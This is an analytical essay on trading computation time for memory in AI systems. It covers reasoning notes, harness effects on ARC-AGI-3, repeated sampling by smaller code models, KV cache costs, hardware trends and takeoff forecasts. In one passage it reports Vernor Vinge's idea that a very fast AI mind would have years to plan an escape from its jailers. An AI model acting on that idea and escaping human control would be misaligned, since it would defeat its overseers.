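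The notes do not account for all of the gain over brief drafts. With notes, the model wrote more than four times as many tokens on MATH, so it also had more time to reason. On the subset, even randomly chosen notes raised accuracy from 43% to 50.2%, while the best search raised it to 56.2%. Much of the improvement therefore did not depend on finding a relevant example.

Complete examples could even lower accuracy. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 55% with brief drafts alone, 61.7% with one summarised example and 43.3% with one complete chain of thought. The summary did not shorten the model's reasoning, and the improvement amounts to about two of the test's 30 problems. Still, this order is what one would expect if irrelevant details in the context can mislead a model, as the incorrect drafts did in Parallel-Distill-Refine.

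### Agents and the ARC-AGI-3 scores

Working in a fixed context is harder for an agent than for a model solving a mathematics problem. An agent acts over many rounds and reads the results, so its context fills up with web pages, files and error messages as well as its own reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues warn that a single document can be longer than the window, so the model could never see all of it at once, and that it could also push everything else out. They suggest reading long files piece by piece, which takes more steps but less room. They also note that models struggle to retain important information when they summarise repeatedly.

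Zhu and colleagues tested LightThinker++ on three sets of web-research tasks with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The ordinary agent's context reached 100,000 tokens within 60 rounds, while the LightThinker++ agent, which archives steps, stayed at 30,000 to 40,000 after 80 rounds. Its average success rate was 4.4 percentage points higher. This is good evidence that an agent does not need its whole history in context. But the method changed what the agent kept, how long it could continue and how it was trained, so the result does not show how much additional rounds help when memory is fixed.

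A much larger difference appeared in September 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the program that connects a model to the test and passes it the results of its actions. The Standard harness is the same for every provider's model, and ARC Prize uses its score for comparisons. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features that OpenAI designed.

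Both scores date from the same day and belong to the same model, so the 37-point difference comes from the harness, not better weights. This suggests that context management can determine whether a strong model completes a long task. But the scores don't show whether the gain came from a larger memory, a better choice of what to keep, or a longer run. To measure what time adds, a test would have to keep the model, harness and context size fixed and vary only the number of tokens the agent may use. A second series would then vary the context size at each token limit.

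## Can many attempts by a smaller model match one attempt by a larger one?

A language model's weights often take up more memory than its KV cache, so the simplest way to save memory is to use a smaller model. The smaller model can then use extra time for repeated sampling, in which it attempts the same problem several times and a selection rule picks one of the answers. Each attempt starts from the same prompt, without access to earlier attempts, so it can't build on them. The attempts differ only because the model chooses its tokens partly at random.

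If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, eight attempts give it an 83% chance of solving it at least once. If the chance on each attempt is 0.1%, eight attempts raise it to only 0.8%, and reaching 83% would take almost 1,800 attempts.

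### Why the average curve flattens

Real tasks include both kinds of problem. Suppose p is 0.2 for half the problems in a set and 0.001 for the other half. One attempt per problem solves 10% of the set on average, eight attempts solve 42%, and fifty solve 52%. By then the model has solved nearly all of the easier half, so further attempts help only with the harder half, and 500 attempts solve only 70% of the set.

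Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern when small language models attempted 128 competition mathematics problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, k, as the formula predicts, but the average over all problems fell much more slowly. Once most problems are solved, the average failure rate falls roughly as k^(−b), where b depends on how many problems have a very small chance, p, of being solved in one attempt. If p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the average failure rate is 1/(k + 1). After eight attempts that is 11%, compared with 0.4% for a single problem with p = 0.5. If b is 0.3, doubling the attempts removes about a fifth of the remaining failures.

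Whether more attempts can make up for a smaller model therefore depends on how far p falls. A drop from 0.5 to 0.2 is easy to make up for, but a drop to nearly zero is hard.

### A 7B model against a 32B model

Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models, on four benchmarks: MBPP+ (378 tasks), HumanEval+ (164), LiveCodeBench (175 competition problems) and BigCodeBench (1,034). The system runs each attempted program on a set of visible tests. Among the programs that pass, it returns the one the model gave the highest average log-probability per token. If none pass, it chooses from all of them by the same rule. The answer counts as correct if it passes a separate set of hidden tests.

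In the table, 3B, 7B and 32B stand for models with about 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each.

| Model | Attempts | Weights | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3B | 1 | 6.2 GB | 61.6% | 77.4% | 9.5% | 41.3% |
| 3B | 8 | 6.2 GB | 74.2% | 87.5% | 19.8% | 58.2% |
| 7B | 1 | 15.2 GB | 69.6% | 82.6% | 16.3% | 47.9% |
| 7B | 8 | 15.2 GB | 77.8% | 89.4% | 27.5% | 62.7% |
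| 32B | 1 | 65.5 GB | 77.9% | 85.1% | 27.1% | 56.6% |
| 32B | 8 | 65.5 GB | 81.8% | 89.0% | 35.1% | 67.1% |

With eight attempts, the 7B model practically matched one attempt by the 32B model on MBPP+ and beat it on the other three benchmarks, though its lead on LiveCodeBench was less than one task, effectively a tie. The 32B model needed about 4.3 times as much memory for weights and KV cache combined. On Nvidia's B200 chip, the 7B model was 1.3 to 5.9 times as fast and used less energy on every benchmark.

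The larger model also gains from more attempts. With eight attempts each, the 32B model was well ahead of the 7B model on three benchmarks and about level on HumanEval+. Repeated sampling let the 7B model match a single attempt by the 32B model, but not an equal number of attempts.

The 3B model with eight attempts beat the 32B model's single attempt on HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench but scored lower on MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench. Even with fifty attempts, it remained slightly below the 32B model's single attempt on those two benchmarks, reaching 77.5% on MBPP+ and 26.3% on LiveCodeBench.

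On LiveCodeBench, the 3B model wrote at least one correct program in fifty attempts on 30.3% of tasks, compared with 37.1% for the 7B model and 42.9% for the 32B model. On each of the other benchmarks, this share varied by at most 2.4 percentage points across model sizes. There, a larger model mostly solves the same tasks more reliably, an advantage that extra attempts can offset.

### Why the extra attempts took little time

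Parallel attempts can share each read of the weights, just as users served together can. Galanti and colleagues estimate the effect with a roofline model, in which each step takes as long as the slower of two processes, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic. Let P be the number of weights, b_w the number of bytes per weight, and B the number of attempts in progress. The chip reads β bytes and performs F operations per second. One step, which adds a token to every attempt, then takes

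max(b_w × P/β, 2 × B × P/F) seconds.

The 2 is there because each weight needs a multiplication and an addition. The two times are equal when B reaches

B* = b_w × F/(2β).

Below B*, reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, so another attempt adds almost no time. With 16-bit weights, b_w is 2 and B* equals F/β. By Singh's figures, that is about 295 for the H100.

On that chip, reading the 7B model's weights takes 4.5 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for eight attempts takes 0.12 milliseconds. Reading the 32B model's weights takes 19.6 milliseconds. If all the answers are equally long, the 7B model should therefore finish eight attempts in less than a quarter of the time the 32B model needs for one.

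Most of the measured gains were smaller, partly because the B200 tests ran 40 to 60 tasks at once. With eight attempts per task, the chip was working on 320 to 480 answers at a time, more than its B* of about 290. A busy server therefore has little spare arithmetic capacity for extra attempts, while a single-user computer has a lot. The roofline model also leaves out the time spent reading KV caches and assumes attempts have similar lengths, although a group of attempts is complete only when the longest one finishes.

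On MBPP+, eight attempts by the 7B model took 1.7 times as long as one, and fifty took 8.9 times as long. Eight attempts produced 93% of the improvement that fifty did.

The trade-off between time and memory changes when time is measured in operations. For answers of equal length, eight attempts by the 7B model need about 1.9 times as many operations as one by the 32B model. On MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench, that is roughly the increase in operations needed to reduce memory by a factor of 4.3. On HumanEval+, the 7B model reached 85.7% in two attempts, matching the 32B model with fewer than half as many operations.

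Attempts made one after another cannot share weight reads, so eight would take about 1.9 times as long as the 32B model's single attempt. Parallel attempts each need their own KV cache, but the programs were short, so eight caches took up only 0.13 GB in total on MBPP+.

### Storing each weight in one bit

Lower precision also saves memory without reducing the number of parameters. Galanti and colleagues compared the 16-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B with a one-bit version, which reduced the weights from 54.7 GB to 3.8 GB. With a single attempt, the one-bit version scored 2.2 to 8.3 points lower on the four benchmarks. With fifty attempts, the share of tasks solved at least once differed by at most 1.5 points between the two versions. The compressed model was less reliable, but it could still solve almost all of the same tasks when given repeated attempts.

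Two attempts were enough for the one-bit version to match the original's single attempt on three benchmarks. On MBPP+ it needed four, although with two it was only 0.04 points short. With these extra attempts, it took 2.4 times as long as the original on MBPP+ and about 1.4 times as long on HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench. On LiveCodeBench it was slightly faster, but the accuracy scores there are hard to interpret because about three quarters of both versions' answers lacked the required code formatting.

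The relative speed also depends on the computer. Four attempts by the one-bit version were 15% to 20% slower than one attempt by the original on an Apple M3 Max, but about 1.6 times as fast on an M5 Pro. The original was too large to run entirely in either machine's 64 GiB of memory, so it also had to use disk space.

### Recognising a correct answer

Repeated sampling works only if the system can tell which attempt is correct. Galanti and colleagues also had the models write their own tests. With up to 500 attempts on each BigCodeBench task, the 7B model produced a correct program for about 80% of tasks, but the system selected a correct one for only 54.7%. Correct and incorrect programs often gave the same results on the tests, so even the best possible selection based on those results would have found a correct program for only 61.7% of tasks. Tests written by the 32B model made little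 difference on the two benchmarks where the researchers tried them. On LiveCodeBench, 57% of tasks had no correct program even among 500 attempts, so better tests could not have helped there.

Tests written by people can also pass incorrect programs. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts are correct and pass, 5% are wrong but pass, and the rest fail. A system that keeps trying until a program passes will be right two thirds of the time, so no number of attempts will let it match a larger model that is right 70% of the time on its first attempt.

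*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Among programs that passed the basic tests, those from weaker models were more likely to fail a more thorough set. Some models could not match a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for each wrong answer, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because tasks that need many attempts tend to be harder and produce more false passes. These findings are compatible with the 7B model's results, since its ceiling only had to be higher than the 32B model's single-attempt accuracy.

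A smaller model may also lack the knowledge a question requires. If it has to guess at random among four possible answers, eight guesses include the right one 90% of the time. But without a way to check them, the system still picks the right answer only a quarter of the time. Programming tasks often come with tests that can check the guesses, but questions about obscure facts usually don't.

None of these experiments measured factual recall with repeated attempts, but a study of how to divide a fixed amount of memory gives indirect evidence. In *Not All Bits Are Equal*, Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2025) compared about 1,700 combinations of model size, precision, reasoning length and number of attempts. Storing more parameters at four bits each generally worked best on difficult science questions, while fewer parameters at higher precision often did better on competition mathematics. Kim and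 colleagues suggest that more parameters help with questions that depend on knowledge because they can store more of it.

### Long attempts and the KV cache

A model can also spend extra time on one longer chain of thought instead of several short attempts. Galanti and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B with the same architecture and memory use. One answered directly and made eight attempts, while the other reasoned first and made one. On MBPP+, they were almost equally accurate, but the eight direct attempts took less than half as long. On HumanEval+, the single attempt with reasoning was both faster and slightly more accurate. On LiveCodeBench, the direct attempts were 1.3 points more accurate and took about as long.

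Combining long reasoning with many parallel attempts can use up the memory that a smaller model saves. According to Kim and colleagues, the weights of Qwen3-4B take up 4.2 GB at eight bits per weight, and the KV cache for a 30,000-token attempt takes another 4.1 GB. Sixteen such attempts in parallel need 65.9 GB of cache, more than the 61 GB needed for the 16-bit weights of Qwen3-32B. In their tests on competition mathematics, parallel attempts with a majority vote were a good use of memory only for models whose weights took up at least about 4.2 GB, and below that size it was better to use a larger model.

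Long attempts also take more time to run in parallel, because they cannot share cache reads. In an example from *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026), the chip reads about 62 GB of weights at every step, and three requests of 32,000 tokens each add 10.6 GB of cache reads. At this rate, cache reads would equal weight reads at about 18 requests, far fewer than the limit of 295 attempts in the roofline calculation.

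*Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes cache reads in the resources needed to produce an answer. Each new token requires reading the cache for all earlier tokens, so the total amount of data read from the cache grows with the square of an attempt's length. It also grows in proportion to the number of attempts and the size of the cache per token. Small models have large caches for their size. For 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 GB for its cache but only 1.2 GB for its weights, while Qwen3-32B needs only 8 GB for its cache.

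If only the arithmetic for the weights counts, a 14B model writing 8,000 tokens uses the same resources as a 4B model writing 24,000. Once cache reads dominate, the 4B model can write only about 9,000 tokens with the same resources. On competition mathematics, Sadhukhan and colleagues found it best to increase model size to about 14B before adding attempts or longer reasoning. For another model family, the threshold was 7B. Their tests of repeated sampling counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct, so poor selection among the attempts does not explain the small models' disadvantage.

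This analysis assumes a data centre where so many requests share each read of the weights that the read adds negligible time per request. Galanti and colleagues mainly consider a computer with one user, where reading the weights takes most of the time, and their programs were short. Sadhukhan and colleagues acknowledge that smaller models may be better on local machines. Making many attempts with a small model is therefore most attractive when few people share the hardware and the answers are short.

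Sparse attention, which reads only the most relevant part of the cache, makes small models more competitive again. From tests with Qwen3-8B and many attempts, Sadhukhan and colleagues calculated that the best way to use each doubling of the computing budget was to generate 1.74 times as many tokens and read 1.18 times as much cache per token. This favours using extra computation for more attempts over reading more of the cache, although the calculation assumed that the best settings for each problem were known in advance.

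### Mathematics, programming and agents

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five inexpensive reasoning models on 350 tasks with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. They measured cost in dollars, not memory, so the results are only indirect evidence about model size. But the tasks include some without tests and some where a failed attempt cannot simply be discarded.

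On 100 programming tasks, making two attempts and using the examples in the problem statement to choose between them raised accuracy by 6.2 points on average. Making three attempts and asking the same model to judge them lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, mostly because the judge often returned no usable choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points. Using the examples to choose among the same programs did better still, with 453 correct answers out of 500, compared with 376 for the original judge. At least one program was correct in 457 cases, so this method was almost as good as perfect selection.

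On 60 mathematics problems, using three attempts and a judge raised accuracy by 4 points on average. The best of the cheaper models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 46 correct answers to 52, while Opus 5.5 solved 57 with one attempt. At peak prices, the extra attempts raised DeepSeek's cost to $0.176 per problem, compared with $0.103 for Opus. At half price, DeepSeek with the extra attempts was cheaper than Opus but still less accurate.

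Choosing a better model can also help more than adding attempts. On the programming tasks, a second attempt raised GLM-5's score from 66% to 81%, but DeepSeek scored 99% with one attempt, at about a sixteenth of the price.

Agent tasks gained the least. An agent's actions change its environment, so Yang and colleagues had the models draft several plans and carry out only one. On 160 tasks that involved using apps, this lowered average accuracy by more than four points. The best result from any of the cheaper models was 51%, compared with 92.5% for Opus. The decline is weak evidence about the value of comparing plans, because two of the models often failed before carrying out any plan. A system that made several full attempts would have to store a copy of the environment's original state and restore it before each new attempt.

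## What should forecasters expect if computing power grows faster than memory?

If computing power grows faster than memory, AI systems should keep improving quickly on problems whose answers are easy to check, and more slowly on projects that depend on many facts at once. The size of this difference depends on how far memory lags, and the hardware figures for 2026 conflict on that.

### Fast minds and slow minds with paper

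In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of experience. He used the example to distinguish a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is a human-level mind that runs faster, from a "strongly superhuman" one, which differs from ours in some deeper way, as ours differs from a dog's. He thought even a weakly superhuman mind would be hard to confine, because a mind a million times as fast as its jailers would have years to plan an escape.

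Besides lacking memory, the dog cannot write or follow written instructions, so a notebook of any size would be useless to it. We therefore cannot tell from this example whether the dog is limited by its working memory or by the way its mind works.

Elsewhere in the essay, Vinge argues that a mind whose capacity never grows could not live forever, because within a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. A mind running at a million times human speed would live through three thousand years in about 26 hours. A mind of fixed capacity eventually has to overwrite old knowledge to store anything new. The tape loop can't be meant literally, though, since a memory the size of a brain has far too many configurations to run through in that time, and new experiences would keep changing it.

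Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes a quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom adds a collective kind, made up of many smaller minds. He thinks the three kinds are good at different tasks but can ultimately achieve the same things, because each could lead to the others.

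In that last claim, memory can grow, because a fast mind that designs a better computer can also use the new computer's memory. A fast mind that can neither build anything nor write anything down cannot add memory this way.

The reading-group guide suggests that a fast single mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well. This is true of ten people who each search a tenth of a library, since one person working ten times as fast could search all of it, but it is less clear for ten engineers who each know one part of an aircraft. The guide answers the objection that groups have more varied knowledge by saying that one fast system could take different approaches at different times. But one fast engineer would have to remember all ten parts, or relearn each one whenever it was needed. Bostrom, writing for Edge, thought that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter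 more than either processing power or memory.

The physicist David Deutsch argues that differences in speed and memory don't limit what people can understand. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes his argument that people can make up for such differences with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. A patient person can carry out any computer program by hand, but at one step per second, it would take 32 years to reproduce one second of a machine that performs a billion steps per second. At 3,000 characters per page, the contents of a 16 GB memory would fill more than five million pages.

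One participant in the discussion objects that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal, and no human has that. Another answers that people can create more memory whenever they need it. Both are correct, but the first point applies to a brain alone and the second to a person with an unlimited supply of paper. Deutsch's argument therefore supports the idea that time can replace speed, but not that it can replace memory. It also assumes that the person already has the right program, which paper doesn't supply.

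Some problems remain hard even with more speed and memory. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes an argument by the researcher Neil Lawrence that predictions eventually become so uncertain that more computing power doesn't help. According to the paper, this limit exists, but people are probably not close to it. It cites a forecasting tournament in which the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. A system that stops improving with more time may have reached such a limit, so a plateau alone doesn't prove that it is short of memory.

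### Growth per chip and growth in total

On individual chips, arithmetic has long grown faster than memory. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), from the research institute Epoch AI, found that across 47 chips, arithmetic performance doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth each doubled every four. At those rates, arithmetic performance grows 20-fold in ten years, and memory capacity and bandwidth each grow less than sixfold. The bandwidth estimate is uncertain, ranging from three to five years per doubling.

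The gap has continued to widen. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, from the venture-capital firm Wing, compares Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 with its new Rubin chip. Low-precision arithmetic speed rose by a factor of at least 56 and memory bandwidth by a factor of 11. Memory capacity rose least, by a factor of 3.6, from 80 GB on the larger version of the A100 to 288 GB on Rubin, according to Nvidia's specifications. Part of the gain in arithmetic comes from using numbers with fewer bits, which also take up less memory, so the raw figures overstate the practical gap.

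Chip designers can shift the balance toward memory if customers will pay for it. According to Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's H200 has 76% more memory than the H100 and the same arithmetic performance.

Large AI systems run on many chips, however, and the totals across all chips show a different pattern. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 per year since 2022. It also estimates that the total bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown by a factor of 4.1 per year (4.0 to 4.5 under different assumptions about the mix of chips), to 70 million terabytes per second. The two estimates come from separate analyses, so the difference between 3.3 and 4.1 may not mean much, but there is no sign in them that bandwidth is falling behind computing capacity worldwide.

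Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure uses a new index that, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Counting only operations would have underestimated that year's growth in the capacity to run agents.

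A 4.6-fold increase in total capacity could let 4.6 times as many agents run with the same context as before, without giving any problem more memory. The exchange rate between time and memory depends on how much one agent can hold in context.

### Context windows

By Epoch AI's count, the longest context windows grew about 30-fold per year from mid-2023 to June 2025. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, had a window of 10 million tokens. But a model may perform poorly on long texts that fit in its window, so Epoch AI also estimated the longest input at which each model could still reach 80% accuracy on two benchmarks. The estimate was 464 tokens for Llama 4 Scout and about 877,000 for the June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a window of only a million tokens.

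On this measure, the usable length for the best models rose more than 250-fold in nine months. This growth rate is very uncertain, though, because individual values vary a great deal. Successive versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 123,000 tokens in March 2025, 14,000 in April, 26,000 in May and 877,000 in June.

Advertised windows have since grown much more slowly, if at all. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted two million tokens in May 2024. In March 2026, Willison, a programmer who follows language models, reported that Anthropic had made a one-million-token window generally available for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. If windows had kept growing 30-fold per year from Gemini's two million, they would have reached about a billion tokens by then.

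Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computation used to train leading language models grows 5-fold per year. At that rate, it would have grown about 19-fold over the same 22 months. This is the best evidence that computing power has been growing faster than the memory available to a single problem. The slower growth in memory may partly reflect a lack of demand, since agents that can write files and summarise old text have less need for a longer context window.

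### A shortage and a fixed limit

The fast memory on AI chips is called high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Epoch AI found that AI chips used more than 90% of all HBM made in 2025, and that demand then exceeded supply, causing prices to jump in early 2026. Micron, one of the three main manufacturers, told investors in December 2025 that it expected supply to remain tight beyond 2026.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* expects a wider shortage soon, especially for agents that work with long contexts. Epoch AI estimates the world's capacity by imagining Kimi K2.6, a leading open model, running on all 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips counted at the end of 2025. The article predicts that the best models will become more expensive and that everyday users will shift to smaller ones. Smaller models are improving fast enough to catch up with today's best, so the article does not predict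 that everyday users will have to accept less capable systems.

A shortage of this kind makes memory expensive but does not set a hard limit on how much a system can have. For a model with the same weights and cache size per token as Llama-3-70B, a context of a million tokens needs 328 GB of cache and 140 GB for the weights, and the total fits on six H100 chips. Another million tokens needs about four more chips. If the price of memory doubles, the longer context costs more, but a company with an important enough problem can still pay for it.

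Some systems have a fixed memory limit, such as a model with a fixed-size state, a phone without internet access, or an agent whose developer has capped its context and doesn't let it write files. Running these systems for longer costs money but never adds memory, and the theorems about bounded state apply to them. A shortage of memory mainly affects how many copies of a good system can run and who can afford them, and has less effect on what the best single system can do. It therefore matters for forecasts of how quickly AI takes over work throughout the economy.

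### Forecasts based on computing power

Many forecasts of a takeoff, a period of very rapid AI progress, measure resources in operations. In his 2023 compute-centric model, Tom Davidson multiplies operations by a factor for better algorithms to get "effective compute", then asks how much of it developers need to train a system that can automate all cognitive work. The model does not include memory as a separate input.

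Leaving memory out of a forecast does no harm while memory keeps growing at its usual rate relative to computation. Suppose each doubling of operations adds two points to a system's score, each doubling of memory also adds two, and memory has doubled once for every two doublings of operations. A forecaster who plots the score against operations will find a gain of three points per doubling. If memory then stops growing, the true gain falls to two points, and the forecast gain is 50% too high.

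This error is hard to detect in past data because operations and memory have grown together. In tests that varied the two separately, keeping a chess program's table at 1 MB removed between a third and three-fifths of the benefit of extra time. No comparable figure exists for leading language models.

The recent acceleration in AI progress also combines the effects of more computation time and more memory. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points per year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning. Reasoning models use more working memory as well as more time.

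### Forecasts based on task length

Other forecasters extrapolate the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This approach includes any gains from memory, because it tracks the tasks models can complete rather than the resources they use. Its weakness is that hours of human work do not measure how much information a task requires. A proof and a repair to a large program may both take ten hours, though the proof may depend on one page of definitions and the repair on hundreds of files.

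People also rely on knowledge from the job to do longer tasks. METR's original 2025 study found that contractors new to a code base took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in it as its maintainers did. The same repair can therefore count as a short task or a long one, depending on whose time the evaluator uses. Extrapolating from tasks that take hours to tasks that take months assumes that AI systems will acquire this knowledge, or manage without it, as readily as they have handled the shorter tasks.

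The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts this. In a June 2025 essay, he argued that language models would be slow to replace employees because they don't improve with practice and feedback as people do. In December 2025, he guessed that AI would need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as a human. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that agents lacked continual learning, meaning they don't retain what a user tells them. He expected overcoming this and other shortcomings to take about a decade. He compared a model's weights to a hazy recollection of its training text, and its context to working memory.

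A context of a million tokens can hold roughly what a new employee reads in the first week or two, but not years of experience. A million tokens is about 750,000 words of English, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words per minute.

An agent can also write notes, and storage for them is almost free. A model writing nonstop at fifty tokens per second would produce about 6 GB of text per year, so an ordinary laptop could store everything it wrote. The difficulty is choosing which few thousand tokens of that record to put into the context at each step. The problem Patel and Karpathy describe is therefore mostly one of selecting and using memories, and buying more memory chips would only partly relieve it.

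A third possibility is to train the model further on its own experience. The weights then become rewritable memory, with far more room than the context. The weights of Llama-3-70B take up 140 GB, compared with at most 2 MB of information in a million tokens of text. Developers would still need a way to add new knowledge without damaging the old.

Recent tests on real work support Patel's caution. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported tests of Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own office. None met the standard it sets for employees, although two of them score highest on its capabilities index. The tests don't establish whether the models failed because they lacked knowledge of the organisation or for reasons unrelated to memory.

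### One hundred times the computation with the same memory

If the world's total computing capacity grows 3.3-fold per year, it rises 100-fold in just under four years. Memory is unlikely to stay constant for that long. On chip trends up to 2023, a 100-fold increase in arithmetic performance took 15 years and came with 14 times as much memory capacity. At the relative growth rates between the A100 and Rubin, the same increase would come with about four times as much memory. Holding memory fixed gives a lower bound on progress and shows which tasks depend most on memory.

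In this scenario, the same computer runs 100 times as long. A chip with 100 times as many arithmetic units but the same memory and bandwidth would be much less useful, because when a model writes one token at a time, the chip already spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

A system with a reliable way to check its answers can make 100 independent attempts in a row while keeping only the current attempt in memory. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, this raises the chance of solving the problem to 63%, but if each has a 0.1% chance, the total is only about 10%. Across a large set of problems, the average failure rate may fall as k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts. With b = 0.3, 100 attempts would cut the failure rate to a quarter of the rate for a single attempt.

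Extra memory would hardly improve these results, but the check has to be very good. If the check passes as many wrong answers as correct ones, the first answer to pass is wrong half the time, no matter how many attempts the system makes.

When a search meets many repeated states, as on the open grid, a path-only search that can manage 20 steps reaches only 23 with 100 times as much time, because each further step multiplies the number of sequences by four. A breadth-first search with 100 times as much time and memory could go from 20 steps to 204, because the number of cells grows with the square of the distance.

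The grid is an extreme case. Storing positions would save much less time on Rubik's Cube, but the number of move sequences grows by a factor of 13.35 with each move, so 100 times the computation extends the search by less than two moves. If search time is about n/m, where n is the number of states in the problem and m is the number of entries in a precomputed table, then 100 times the computation allows 100 times as many states with the same table, or 10,000 times as many if the table is also 100 times larger. On problems like these, better knowledge, such as a rule that excludes repeats or a more accurate heuristic, can help more than extra computation or memory.

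A long project may depend on more relevant facts than fit in the model's context. Suppose the project depends on 10 million tokens of documents and the model can read a million at a time. If the model needs one fact from anywhere in the documents, it can read them in ten parts, and 100 times the computation is more than enough to do so.

Combining facts takes more computation. To check every pair of passages for conflicts, the model could divide the documents into 20 blocks of 500,000 tokens and read each of the 190 pairs of blocks together. It would read 190 million tokens, or 19 times the length of the documents. To find conflicts that appear only when three passages are read together, it would need to divide the documents into 30 blocks and read all 4,060 combinations of three, or 406 times the length. The extra computation is therefore enough to check pairs but not triples. A good index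 would greatly reduce these numbers, but only if the model could tell in advance which passages it would likely need to read together.

Running longer can even make such a project less reliable. If the model periodically replaces its context with a summary, a run 100 times as long needs about 100 times as many summaries. Suppose each summary has a 99% chance of keeping a particular early fact. The fact then has a 37% chance of surviving 100 summaries. Once lost, it cannot be recovered by further computation if it came from a conversation that nobody recorded. An agent could save the fact to a file and look it up later, but its memory would then no longer be constant.

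These estimates combine a few measurements with many assumptions.

| Task type | Measured or calculated exactly | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | Average failures fall as a power of the number of attempts, in tests on small models | The success rate per attempt, b = 0.3, and the accuracy of the check |
| Repeated states | Cells on the grid and the branching factor of Rubik's Cube | That real problems resemble one of these puzzles |
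| Long projects | The number of combinations of blocks | The size of the documents, perfect use of the context, no index, and 99% retention per summary |

The evidence for the third row is the weakest, although that row describes the work that matters most to forecasts of automation. Nobody appears to have measured how often leading agents lose a needed fact when they summarise, or how often real projects require three or more distant facts at once.

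### How to tell that memory has become the limit

The most direct test, still missing for ARC-AGI-3, would vary an agent's context size and token limit separately. If memory is the limit, accuracy at each context size will plateau as the agent uses more tokens, and a larger context will raise the plateau. Evaluators would have to rule out other causes of a plateau, such as an unreliable check or a tendency to finish early, which some models showed when they ran beyond the length they had trained for.

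An evaluator could also have someone who knows the project write the agent a short brief for each step, containing every relevant fact. If the agent then succeeds where it used to fail, it had been failing because it couldn't hold or find the facts. Testing it with a larger context and no brief would show which was the problem. If the brief makes no difference, more memory is unlikely to help either. Epoch AI's office tasks would suit this test because the staff know what a new colleague would need to be told.

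Time-horizon measurements would provide a warning if evaluators also recorded how much information each task requires. They could then compare tasks that take people equally long but require very different amounts of information. If progress slowed on the tasks that require the most information but continued on the others, extrapolating from the average of all tasks would soon produce forecasts that are too optimistic.

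A memory shortage would show up in hardware markets sooner than a fixed limit would. In the latest figures, the capacity to run agents is growing faster than computing capacity. If that reversed and developers began to charge more for long contexts, memory would be limiting the number of agents in use. Pricing was mixed in March 2026. According to Willison, Google charged extra for prompts above 200,000 tokens with Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI for those above 272,000 with GPT-5.4, while Anthropic had just dropped its premium for contexts of up to a million tokens.
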